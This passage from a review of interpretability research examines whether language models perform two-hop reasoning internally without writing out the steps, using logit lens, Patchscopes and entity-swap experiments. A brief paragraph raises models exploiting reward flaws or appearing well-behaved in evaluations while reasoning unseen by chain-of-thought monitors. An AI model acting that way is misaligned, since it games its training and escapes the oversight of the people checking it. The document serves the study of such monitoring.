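Neither version improved accuracy on direct two-hop answers. On the training questions, the added loss went to zero, so the lens at layer 10 showed the right spouse almost perfectly. On the held-out questions, the loss fell erratically and stayed near 10, which is close to chance and means the lens gave the right name a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The variant did no better, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

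The experiment didn't test whether a readable bridge entity helps a model to answer, because the bridge entity didn't become readable on the held-out questions. Llama learned to produce the right names at layer 10 for the questions it trained on without learning a general way to find them. It had stored the spouses in the held-out triplets, since it could name them when asked. It may have retrieved them at a later layer or another position, where this loss wasn't applied.

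A positive lens reading also doesn't prove that the model used the decoded name to answer. On the training questions, the lens showed the right name because training had put it there. Balesni and colleagues point out that their loss rewarded the model for finding the bridge entity but not for using it to look up the second fact. They suggest a loss that would reward the bridge entity's influence on the answer, but it would require second-order gradients, which are difficult to compute for large models.

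### New facts that models do combine

Models did better when both facts of a triplet appeared in the same training document. When Balesni and colleagues trained Llama this way, it answered some of the held-out questions directly. Adding irrelevant details between the two facts, such as Russ's height, did little harm. With facts about three other couples in between, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten couples in between, accuracy dropped to chance, though the loss was still slightly lower for the right city than for a wrong one.

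This may not be two-hop reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when both facts appear in the same document, the model learns to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", which is a shortcut by the usual definition. If so, the model connected the facts during training and didn't need to combine them when it answered.

In another version, Llama was not fine-tuned, and the prompt contained the two relevant facts mixed with those of ten other triplets, in random order. Llama again answered some questions correctly. It didn't have to recall anything, because attention could find both facts in the text. In the January 2026 tests, a stronger model, Opus 4.5, was given a lookup table for every hop, with the problem and tables repeated. It solved all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

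But larger models don't automatically have this skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The prompt had seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for a birth year that the model could find only by combining two of the earlier sentences. The largest transformers got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

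Reasoning over facts in the prompt may matter more for oversight than reasoning over recalled facts. Balesni and colleagues note that a model trying to exploit a flaw in its reward, or to look well-behaved in an evaluation, might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, so it wouldn't need to recall two unrelated pieces of trivia.

Their most convincing positive result came from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. They made 17 small datasets that linked fictional people to real things, and fine-tuned Llama on about 20 such facts at a time. For example, one fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked for the release year of her favourite language, which Llama could have learned only in its original training. Llama got more than 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the real ones, and about 20% of the two-hop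 questions. It was unlikely to answer a two-hop question correctly without the real fact, so the highest score it could be expected to reach was about 65%, and 20% is nearly a third of that.

Balesni and colleagues reported in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper that, to their surprise, models "completely fail" when the facts are learned separately. In the later version, they conclude that models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning", although they still report the same failure for two invented facts.

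Shortcuts are possible for some questions in this experiment, though hard to imagine for others. Another of the paper's examples has Nadia Hassan-Virtanen born in Finland, and Virtanen is a Finnish surname, so Llama might have guessed her country from her name. Her name offers no similar clue to her favourite programming language, so Llama must have used her link to Scala in some way to answer questions that depend on it. The answers don't show when it used that link. Llama may have gone from Nadia to Scala to the year while answering. Or fine-tuning may have made its representation of Nadia resemble that of Scala, including the year, in which case there would be no separate step to find.

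### Why one real fact makes a difference

Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that the failures occur because a model's internal outputs and inputs may not have the same form. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to start from "Hay" as an input. A two-hop question requires it to use its own output as an input halfway through the layers. A chain of thought avoids the problem by turning "Hay" into an ordinary token. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why one real fact helps.

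In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts about meaningless symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop examples. The model eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop examples, even when the first had not. When the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained the model.

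Using the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues could see the bridge entity by layer 5, and the answer became more probable in later layers. They report that even when the model failed, its lower layers represented the bridge entity correctly, but its upper layers couldn't use it. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers therefore learn to look up a fact only if the model has been trained on it as a second hop. The model did much better on the questions it had failed after the researchers trained its upper layers on the missing second-hop facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens.

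This fits the results on Llama fairly well. During its original training, Llama probably had some practice at using facts about Scala after working out that a text was about Scala. It had no such practice with Hay's birthplace. But the two studies differ on the bridge entity, which was readable when the small model failed but not at layer 10 when Llama failed. Balesni and colleagues checked only that one layer and position, and the small model, which has eight layers and was trained on symbols, may fail for different reasons than Llama.

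### Spurious successes and spurious failures

Balesni and colleagues use *spurious success* for cases where a model appears to reason but has memorised the answer or used a shortcut, and *spurious failure* for cases where an artificial test makes a model look less capable than it is. Their own experiment with two invented facts could be a spurious failure. Each new name appeared in only two facts, within a single round of fine-tuning, while Scala appeared in a great many contexts in Llama's training data. From that experiment alone, they might have concluded that models can't combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps, and that people who monitor chains of thought have little to worry about.

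Prompts can also cause spurious failures. On the sums of two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when the prompt gave the question once with no examples, and 84.7% on the same facts when the prompt repeated the question five times.

A lens can help identify a spurious success. If "86" ranks high in the middle layers while a model answers the Tesla question, it is more plausible that the model went through Tesla's age, especially if "86" doesn't rank high on similar questions about other people. If "86" never shows up, a shortcut is more likely, but the lens may also have missed the number. Yang and colleagues analyzed hidden states and found that models represented the bridge entity more often on the types of questions they answered well. We would expect this if the right answers came from two-hop reasoning, but a model could represent the year 1984 and still get "United States" from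 the country's link to Johansson.

When a model answers incorrectly, a lens can help narrow down where the process failed. The bridge entity may never appear, it may appear too late for the second lookup, or it may appear early enough but go unused, as in the small model of Zhang and colleagues. A test that checks only answers scores all three cases as zero. But in the last two, the model did carry out an unwritten step, which counts when the goal is to find out what a model computes without writing it down.

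## Decoding the bridge entity in two-hop questions

If a model completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder, a lens may be able to decode his name from the hidden states before the model outputs the answer. Since 2024, researchers have looked for such bridge entities in open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and in small models trained on facts the researchers wrote. They often find the bridge entity, but their findings differ on the layer at which it appears, whether it has to appear before the answer, and how much a correct answer depends on it.

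### Recall and use in Llama 2

For *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. They read the hidden state at the last token of the words that describe the bridge entity, here the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their *entity recall score* is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the entity's name:

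EntRec_n = log softmax(W_U norm(h_n))["Stevie"]

A single score means little, because a lens can give some names high scores on any prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with an altered one that no longer implies Stevie Wonder, changing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). The first hop counts as a success if "Stevie" scores higher on the original prompt, which would happen half the time by chance. Changing the song keeps the word "singer", so a higher score can't come from a general expectation of singers' names. Changing the relation keeps the title, so a higher score can't come only from the title's association with Stevie Wonder.

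For the second hop, they measured how closely the model's output for the two-hop prompt matches its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With p_2 and p_1 for the two output distributions and H for cross-entropy, their *consistency score* is

Cnst = −½ H(p_2, p_1) − ½ H(p_1, p_2)

The score doesn't involve the correct answer, so the test works even if the model has the wrong mother in mind for both prompts. Yang and colleagues then moved the hidden state a tiny distance in the direction that increases recall fastest:

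h′ = h + α ∇EntRec(h)

If consistency rises as α increases from zero, then shifting the state towards "Stevie" also moves the answer towards what the model outputs about Stevie Wonder's mother. In a model with random weights, consistency rose half the time.

| Share of prompts at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
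| More recall increases consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is fairly strong and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second hop is moderate and does not grow. Yang and colleagues thought the flat trend for the second hop might reflect a basic limit of current architectures or training. But newer models are much better at answering two-hop questions directly, as the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro on the number chains show, so the trend within Llama 2 is not a good guide to larger models.

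These percentages count only the direction of a change, so a climb by "Stevie" from rank 20,000 to rank 19,000 counts as much as a jump to rank 1. The 71% also comes from layer 31, the last layer of the 7B model (counting from 0), where the logit lens gives the model's next-token prediction. "Stevie" is a natural next word after "the singer of 'Superstition'". The 63% is better evidence of a reasoning step the model doesn't write out, since that peak is at layer 20.

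In the 7B model, both hops succeeded on 46% of prompts when the song changed and on 38% when the relation changed, compared with 25% by chance. But if the two hops were independent, we would expect about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45%, so the joint figure adds little evidence that one hop leads to the other.

Success rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. In the 70B model, 34 of the 52 types had a first-hop success rate above 80% when the song (or its equivalent) changed, but only 5 types did for the second hop. Questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem had high success rates on both hops in all three models. At most 12 types showed what Yang and colleagues call strong evidence for the whole route. They report in their abstract that models used the route in more than 80% of the prompts for such types, but the threshold for both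 hops together was 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. They say their results may be a lower bound, since they tracked one layer at a time at a single position and a model may spread the work over several.

### Where the entities appear

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for both the bridge entity and the answer in the model's hidden states. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono, they read the states at the end of "Imagine" and at the final "is". They decoded each state with Patchscopes instead of the logit lens, inserting it into a second prompt that makes the model name and describe whatever the state represents.

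They dropped questions that a model could still answer without the song or without the word "performer", and kept those where it knew the first fact. For questions that the model answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first produced each name. The share of questions for which it ever did so is in brackets.

| Model (number of layers) | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at "is" | Ono at "is" |
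|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In every model, Lennon appears at "Imagine" at a much earlier layer than Ono appears at "is". Biran and colleagues conclude that the lower layers identify the performer at the song's position, the middle layers pass information to the last position, and the upper layers identify the spouse there. To check the middle step, they blocked attention from the last position to the song, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last position with two readout methods.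 At least one of these three tests detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions.

At "is", however, the answer appears before the bridge entity on average in three of the four Llama models. This is compatible with two hops if the model looks up the spouse using the copy of Lennon at "Imagine". The later copy at "is" may then be a by-product.

The scoring was generous. Biran and colleagues inserted each state into every layer of the second run, generated three continuations each time, and counted a success if any continuation mentioned the right name. For a model with 32 layers, that is about 3,000 continuations per question and position. More attempts increase the percentages, and because the table records the first success, a chance success at an early layer also lowers the average layer.

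The name nevertheless seems to be present much earlier than the logit lens detects it. States from low layers produced "John Lennon" when the second run could process them further. States from high layers rarely did so unless Biran and colleagues inserted them after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. A low-layer state can therefore represent the bridge entity in a form that further layers can turn into a name but the unembedding alone can't.

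### Running out of layers

Biran and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. The bridge entity was often decodable at "Imagine" in these cases too. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes found it in 46% of them, the same share as for correct answers, but at layer 11.9 on average instead of 8.9. The delay was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. A late first hop could explain the failures in Llama 3 8B, since it leaves fewer layers for the second, but the results for the other three models don't support this explanation.

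To test whether depth was the problem, they devised *back-patching*. They ran the question once, saved the hidden state at one position after a high layer, and ran the question again with that state inserted at the same position in a lower layer. For instance, if the state after layer 20 represents Lennon, inserting it at layer 8 lets the model process that representation with layers it had already used. The procedure needs no training and no information about who the performer is.

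Some choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. In Llama 3 8B, the figure was 39% at "Imagine" and 47% at "is".

These are best-case numbers. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of a higher and a lower layer worked, which they could tell only because they knew the answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and one with 80 has 3,160. With so many attempts, some corrections may be luck, and it would help to know how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept all correct answers correct, but this too requires only one harmless pair per question. They don't propose back-patching as a practical way to answer questions.

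Even so, a correction shows that the model's weights can produce the answer from that prompt if the hidden state goes through some layers again. The original pass may have failed because too few layers remained after the first hop. If the second hop needs eight layers, a 32-layer model has enough left when the first hop ends at layer 12, but not when it ends at layer 28. The pass may also have failed because the layers that store who married whom come before the layer where the first hop ends.

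Back-patching fixes both problems at once, so its results can't show which one matters. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to store invented facts in the right order of layers, but accuracy stayed close to chance, which is evidence that layer order isn't the only problem.

### Correct answers with no visible bridge entity

A model can also answer correctly without any sign of the bridge entity. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) prompted Llama 3 3B with pairs of inputs and answers, such as film titles and the birth years of the films' directors, and had it continue the pattern. The prompts never mention directors, to avoid nudging the model towards two hops. Khandelwal and Pavlick kept only cases in which the model could do each hop separately as well as the whole task, which left 12 of the 18 tasks with enough examples.

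Each example's score was the reciprocal of the intermediate word's best rank in the logit lens, so first place scored 1 and tenth place scored 0.1. On average, correct answers showed a clear peak for the intermediate word between the input and the answer. But this average combines two very different groups, since about 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The English opposite appeared as an intermediate word in nearly every example that asked for a word's opposite in Spanish, while the director appeared in almost none of those that asked for the birth year of a film's director. Results could differ even between tasks of the same form, such as adding 10 and doubling compared with adding 100 and doubling.

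The readings said little about success. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate word explained only 22% of the variance in accuracy.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the model's embeddings better predict whether the intermediate word appears. They tested how well one shift, applied to every input in a task, maps the input's embedding to the answer's unembedding. When the shift fitted a task well, the intermediate word tended to be absent, and the fit explained 65% of the variance between tasks. They suggest that the model handles such tasks in one step. The correlation is strong but covers only a dozen tasks, and a shift may fit some tasks simply because their answers resemble one another, as birth years do.

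The logit lens could have missed some directors, given how late it showed names in the other studies. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes, so such misses are less likely to explain the whole pattern.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The studies so far mostly used two hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) used MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops and known intermediate answers. A three-hop question might be "What is the capital of the country where the performer of 'Imagine' was born?" The answers to its hops are Lennon, the United Kingdom and London. If a model resolved the hops in order, Lennon should become decodable first and London last.

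The researchers used the same Patchscopes procedure as Biran and colleagues, on questions for which the model also got every single fact right. They compared the first bridge entity at the subject ("Imagine") with the answer at the last token. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Hops | First bridge entity at the subject | Answer at the last token | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
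| 2 | layer 4.61 | layer 10.11 | 37% |
| 3 | layer 4.08 | layer 4.64 | 46% |
| 4 | layer 5.61 | layer 4.24 | 70% |

On four-hop questions, the average order is reversed, and the reversal is complete at the last token. There the answer comes first, at layer 4.24, followed by the third bridge entity at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43. The researchers report no reversal on two-hop questions, which is true of the averages, but the answer came first in 37% of the individual two-hop questions for which both names were decodable.

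GPT-J, the other model tested, shows no such reversal on average. On four-hop questions, the first bridge entity appeared at an average layer of 5.37 and the answer at 9.47, though GPT-J answered only 42 of these questions correctly.

Early readings from Patchscopes are noisy. If the inserted state represents little, the model may write about any well-known country or city, and sometimes this happens to be the expected one. The researchers therefore compared each generated text with the question and removed the least similar 90%, either across the whole dataset or separately for each question. On Llama 3's four-hop questions, the dataset-wide filter reduced the gap from 1.37 layers to 0.17, with the answer at 5.76 and the first bridge entity at 5.93. The per-question filter reduced it to 0.78. The inversion remains under both filters, but only barely under the dataset-wide one. Neither filter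 can remove every lucky guess, because a guess may well fit the question's topic.

#### Broad recall, then selection

The researchers argue that the lower layers recall many related facts at once and attention in the higher layers selects the ones relevant to the answer, so the model doesn't work through the chain one hop at a time. Recall can build up from layer to layer at one position, or from the accumulated context at a later position. The last token can therefore represent London at an early layer, before it represents Lennon, because "capital", "country" and "Imagine" together suggest London.

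They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes. For a question with n hops, the two main routes are

P(answer) ≈ P(hops) · P(e_1 | e_0, r_1) · … · P(e_n | e_(n−1), r_n) + P(direct) · P(e_n | direct)

where the e's are the entities, the r's are the relations, and a remainder covers all other routes. Suppose the model takes the hops with weight 0.6 and gets each one right 70% of the time. The direct route has weight 0.4 and is right 30% of the time, however long the chain. With two hops, the routes contribute 0.29 and 0.12, so the direct route accounts for 29% of the correct answers. With four hops, they contribute 0.14 and 0.12, and its share rises to 45%. If direct recall doesn't get harder as fast as chaining does, we would expect more early answers on longer questions, as the table shows.

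This account also reinterprets back-patching as a way to supply the lower layers with facts that the model had failed to recall there. It is flexible enough to fit most of the earlier results because it treats step-by-step order as the most common route, not the only one. But few readings could contradict it unless someone measures the weights of the routes independently.

#### Does the order of readings show the order of computation?

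An answer that can be decoded at layer 4 can't be the result of a chain whose first step finishes at layer 6. It could be a guess that happens to match the answer the model later works out. Or the layer 4 state may represent only "capital" and "British singer", and the second run of the Patchscope may have turned these into "London".

The researchers ran a causal test that bears on this. They added noise to the subject's embedding, saved the resulting hidden states, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. The drop in the probability of the correct answer shows how much the model relied on the original state:

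effect = P_normal(answer) − P_patched(answer)

In GPT-J, replacing low-layer states near the end of the question had a larger effect than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacing low-layer states near the end had a much smaller effect than replacing those at the subject. Yet Llama 3 8B shows the clearest inversion, while in GPT-J the answer does not, on average, appear first. The order in which words become decodable is therefore a poor guide to what the answer depends on, even in the study that discovered the inversion.

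### The Jacobian lens on the same kind of question

The lens also affects the order. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) applied both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. The model had to name the capital of the state or country containing a given city, as in "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities correctly and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. In most of its mistakes, it gave the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

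The Jacobian lens ranked the right US state among its top five words at the city token from layer 7 (the median), while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. "Dallas" ranked first there for most of the network, so a chart of only the top word would have hidden "Texas". As a control, Zahedi and colleagues looked for the state from a different question, such as California on the Dallas prompt, and it never entered the top five at the city token with either lens.

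This control matters because the lens shows many states that aren't part of any answer. At "containing", before the question names a city, the top words in the higher layers include "Maryland", "Florida" and "Arizona". At the final "is", "Illinois" ranks first at several layers before "Texas" does. Such words show that the model is predicting some state, but not that it has identified which one.

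At the final token, the Jacobian lens decoded the state at an earlier layer than the capital in 92% of the US questions, with medians of layers 23 and 27. For cities outside the US, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases. Zahedi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a memorised link from city to capital. But when they swapped the decoded country for another one at the city token, the answer nearly always changed to match, so the country seems to matter even where the layer order suggests a memorised link.

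The gap between layers 7 and 22 fits the earlier results. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens and found the clearest signs of recall in the upper half of Llama 2 7B, while Patchscopes found the bridge entity at layer 9 on average in the same model. Someone who reads only one position with the logit lens could easily conclude that the first hop happens too late to be useful. However, the gap was measured on single-word names in one prompt format, using only questions that a fairly small model answered correctly.

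### Models trained on known facts

Some researchers control what a model can memorise by training a small transformer from scratch on invented facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), an early example, studies *grokking*, in which a model memorises its training examples and starts to generalise only after much more training. According to Biran and colleagues, this work found a route through the layers similar to the one they describe.

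Zhang and colleagues trained their eight-layer model on the same kind of data, with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 20 random links per entity, for 40,000 facts in total. A two-hop question is three symbols long, an entity followed by two relations. The model can identify the bridge entity once it has read the first relation, and it outputs the answer after the second.

By layer 5, the logit lens showed the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. At the position of the second relation, it mainly showed the relation itself up to layer 5, after which the relation's probability fell and the answer's rose. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat layer 5 as the point where the first hop ends and the second begins.

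This order developed during training. Early on, when the model had memorised the two-hop examples but could not answer new ones, the answer became probable while the bridge entity was still unclear. Once the model began to generalise, the bridge entity came first. In this model, an early answer was a sign of memorisation, which we can say with confidence because the training data and test scores are both known.

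Even if the bridge entity can be decoded, the second hop might not be able to use it. Zhang and colleagues took the layer-5 state for an entity from one fact and inserted it into a two-hop question that reached the same entity through a different fact. Early in training, the model usually answered incorrectly after this swap. The success rate later rose along with the model's accuracy on new questions, so generalisation seems to require the model to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. Replacing the state with noise lowered performance, so the model was using that state.

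They then blocked attention from the second relation to the first in layers 6 to 8, and accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. When the model recalled a single fact, blocking attention from the relation to the entity in those layers had little effect, and one linear map could predict the final state from layer 5 almost perfectly. Both results support their view that single facts don't train the upper layers to look anything up.

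*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge (2025)* describes a related mismatch. The model learns one fact in which a leads to b and another in which b leads to c. The researchers took the hidden state in which the model had computed b and used it in place of the usual input for b in the second fact. On combinations unlike those in training, the model could not produce c. This fits the hypothesis of Balesni and colleagues about mismatched outputs and inputs. The remedy is to add trivial examples in which b leads to b.

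Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect by changing the architecture. They made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the model runs the same four layers twice. The second pass can then use any fact that the first pass can. On questions whose second fact had never appeared in a two-hop example, accuracy rose from near chance to 97% if the first fact had appeared in such an example, and to 84% if it hadn't. With real facts in ordinary sentences, the figures were 79% and 66%.

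They also compared the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with the same entity's state at layer 1 when it appears in the text. The cosine similarity was about zero in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model.

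## Changing the decoded bridge entity to see whether the answer changes

When a lens shows "spider" and the model then answers "8", the model may have used "spider" to look up the number of legs, or it may have reached "8" by a shortcut. To tell these cases apart, researchers replace "spider" with another animal, such as "ant", in the hidden states and let the model finish. The answer should change to "6" if the model was using "spider" and stay "8" if it was using the shortcut.

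Replacing "spider" with another entity is a stronger test than deleting it. Almost any damage to the hidden states can make an answer worse, but a replacement should produce one particular new answer, which nothing in the prompt would lead the model to output.

### Exchanging two coordinates

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers make this replacement with the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to every token at each layer (the token's row of W_U J_n). Let v_s be the direction for "spider" and v_t the direction for "ant", and let V be the matrix with these two as its columns. The *coordinate swap* is

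c = V⁺ h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of v_s and v_t that together best approximate the hidden state h. These amounts are the coordinates c, and σ swaps them. The second line subtracts the old amounts of v_s and v_t from h and adds the swapped amounts.

If each hidden state has only three numbers, let v_s be (1, 0, 0) for "spider", v_t be (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant" and h be (2.3, 0.4, 3). Then h equals 2v_s + 0.5v_t plus a remainder of (0, 0, 3), so c is (2, 0.5). Swapping the two coefficients changes h to (1.7, 1.6, 3). The third number stays at 3 because neither direction involves it. We need the pseudoinverse because the two directions overlap. The dot product of v_t and h would give 1.7 for "ant" instead of 0.5, because the "spider" part contributes 1.2.

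Gurnee and colleagues apply the swap at every token position and across a band of layers. A single swap might not last, since a later layer could recompute "spider" from the prompt. This swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6", although the prompt still mentioned webs and legs.

The decoded word can be in a different language from the answer. When a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English before the model answered 大 ("big"). After the researchers replaced these with "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). The outside assessment *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* cautions that words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar directions, so the English words may not be as separate a step as they seem.

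### How often the swap works

In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-hop prompts with known bridge entities and chose each replacement at random from the same category, such as another animal. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the replacement became the model's top output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each prompt provided one trial, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so we can't tell whether the two larger models differ from Haiku.

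### Does the bridge entity's direction contain the answer?

The swap could also change the answer without the model looking anything up. The direction for "spider" may itself point partly towards "8", and the direction for "ant" partly towards "6", in which case exchanging the animals would insert the new answer directly.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. If the animal swap worked only because it also inserted an answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge entities took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This leaves a stretch of layers where swapping the animals changes the answer but swapping the numbers does little. We would expect this if the model has already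 identified the animal but not yet retrieved its number of legs.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers a related explanation, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The direction for "Paris" may be close to the sum of the direction for "France" and a general "capital city" direction. The model could then work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two directions. Swapping "France" would still change the answer, even though the model had not chained two lookups. Khandelwal and Pavlick's results make this more plausible, since they found that a single shift from input to answer fits some tasks well.

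The reviewer thinks this is unlikely to explain the Claude results, because if it did, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well at the same layers. But in the reviewer's own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the bridge entity had a weak effect, and swapping the answer was consistently more effective. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris. The timing result may therefore not hold for other models and questions, and each new swap experiment needs this control.

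One example from Gurnee and colleagues is hard to explain in either of these ways. The prompt contains a history of choices between A and B that ends in A, and a note that the last outcome made the model happy or sad. The model has to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping them changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. The word "switch" has no general link to the letter B, which is the right answer only because the last choice was A, so the model must have combined the decoded strategy with the history.

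### The part of the bridge entity that a lens can read

A hidden state may represent a bridge entity in many directions besides the one for its name. To find out how much these matter, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each bridge entity without using the lens. For China, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all bridge entities. The result is a probe p, which they split into two parts:

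p = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_25 v_25 + r

The v's are 25 token directions, chosen together with their nonnegative weights to approximate p. Their weighted sum, the vocabulary-aligned part, typically explains only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, and the remainder r accounts for the rest.

They then exchanged bridge entities on 90 two-hop prompts, using one part at a time:

| What they exchanged | Answers that followed the replacement |
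|---|---|
| The token directions for the two names | 60% |
| The vocabulary-aligned parts of the probes | 61% |
| The remainders | 28% |
| The remainders, with the vocabulary-aligned part held fixed | 6% |

The small vocabulary-aligned part, which a lens can read, therefore has more influence on the answer than the much larger remainder. Exchanging the remainder still changed more than a quarter of the answers, but most of this effect disappeared when the researchers held the vocabulary-aligned part at its values from the original run. They conclude that the remainder affects the answer mainly by causing later layers to update the vocabulary-aligned part. However, holding that part fixed also keeps "China" in place for every later layer, so the 6% shows only that the remainder rarely overrides it.

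### What failed swaps may mean

The swap failed in 30% of trials on Sonnet and Opus. In these cases, the model may have used a shortcut, the token direction may have matched the model's representation poorly, or the swap may have been too weak.

A test on simpler prompts helps separate these explanations. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that name a country, month, animal or number and ask for a fact about it, such as "the capital of France is". Swapping "France" and "China" gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. But across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, while number-word swaps worked in none of 48. Month swaps sometimes worked, and animal swaps rarely did.

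A model can't name the capital of France without using France in some form, so shortcuts that bypass the named item are an unlikely explanation for these failures. The method must often miss what the model uses. Swaps tended to fail when the original hidden state had little similarity to the named item's token direction. The model usually kept its original answer in these cases, but the new answer often appeared further down its list of predictions. When the researchers doubled the swap's strength, 101 of the 192 trials succeeded.

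*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains why such errors hurt interventions more than readings. A token direction only approximates the direction the model uses for a concept. Removing it leaves part of the concept behind, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also adds more of the error. Reading the word may only require that it rank near the top.

The Jacobian lens's directions are a poor match for names that span several tokens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answers "Russian", and swapping the directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, doesn't change that answer. Gurnee and colleagues got "German" when they used the template lens, which has a direction for each whole name. Over 112 pairs, swaps with the Jacobian lens worked much less often for names of several tokens than for single-token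 names, while swaps with the template lens worked about as often for both. The bridge entities in the 50-prompt test were all single tokens, so name length can't explain the failures there, but the 70% success rate probably doesn't apply to questions about people with longer names, such as John Lennon or Stevie Wonder.

The number words are harder to interpret. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of the hidden state that a lens can read, or it may represent them in directions that don't line up with the number tokens.

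### Removing the readable words

A swap changes one concept at a time, but in another set of experiments, Gurnee and colleagues removed the several concepts that the lens showed most strongly. At each position, over a band of layers, they found the ten most active token directions and set the hidden state's component along each to zero. They didn't remove tokens that were among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the procedure wouldn't simply block the answer.

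Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of the two-hop prompts correctly. Applying the procedure to the widest band of layers reduced its accuracy to almost zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the same procedure changed the model's predictions much less.

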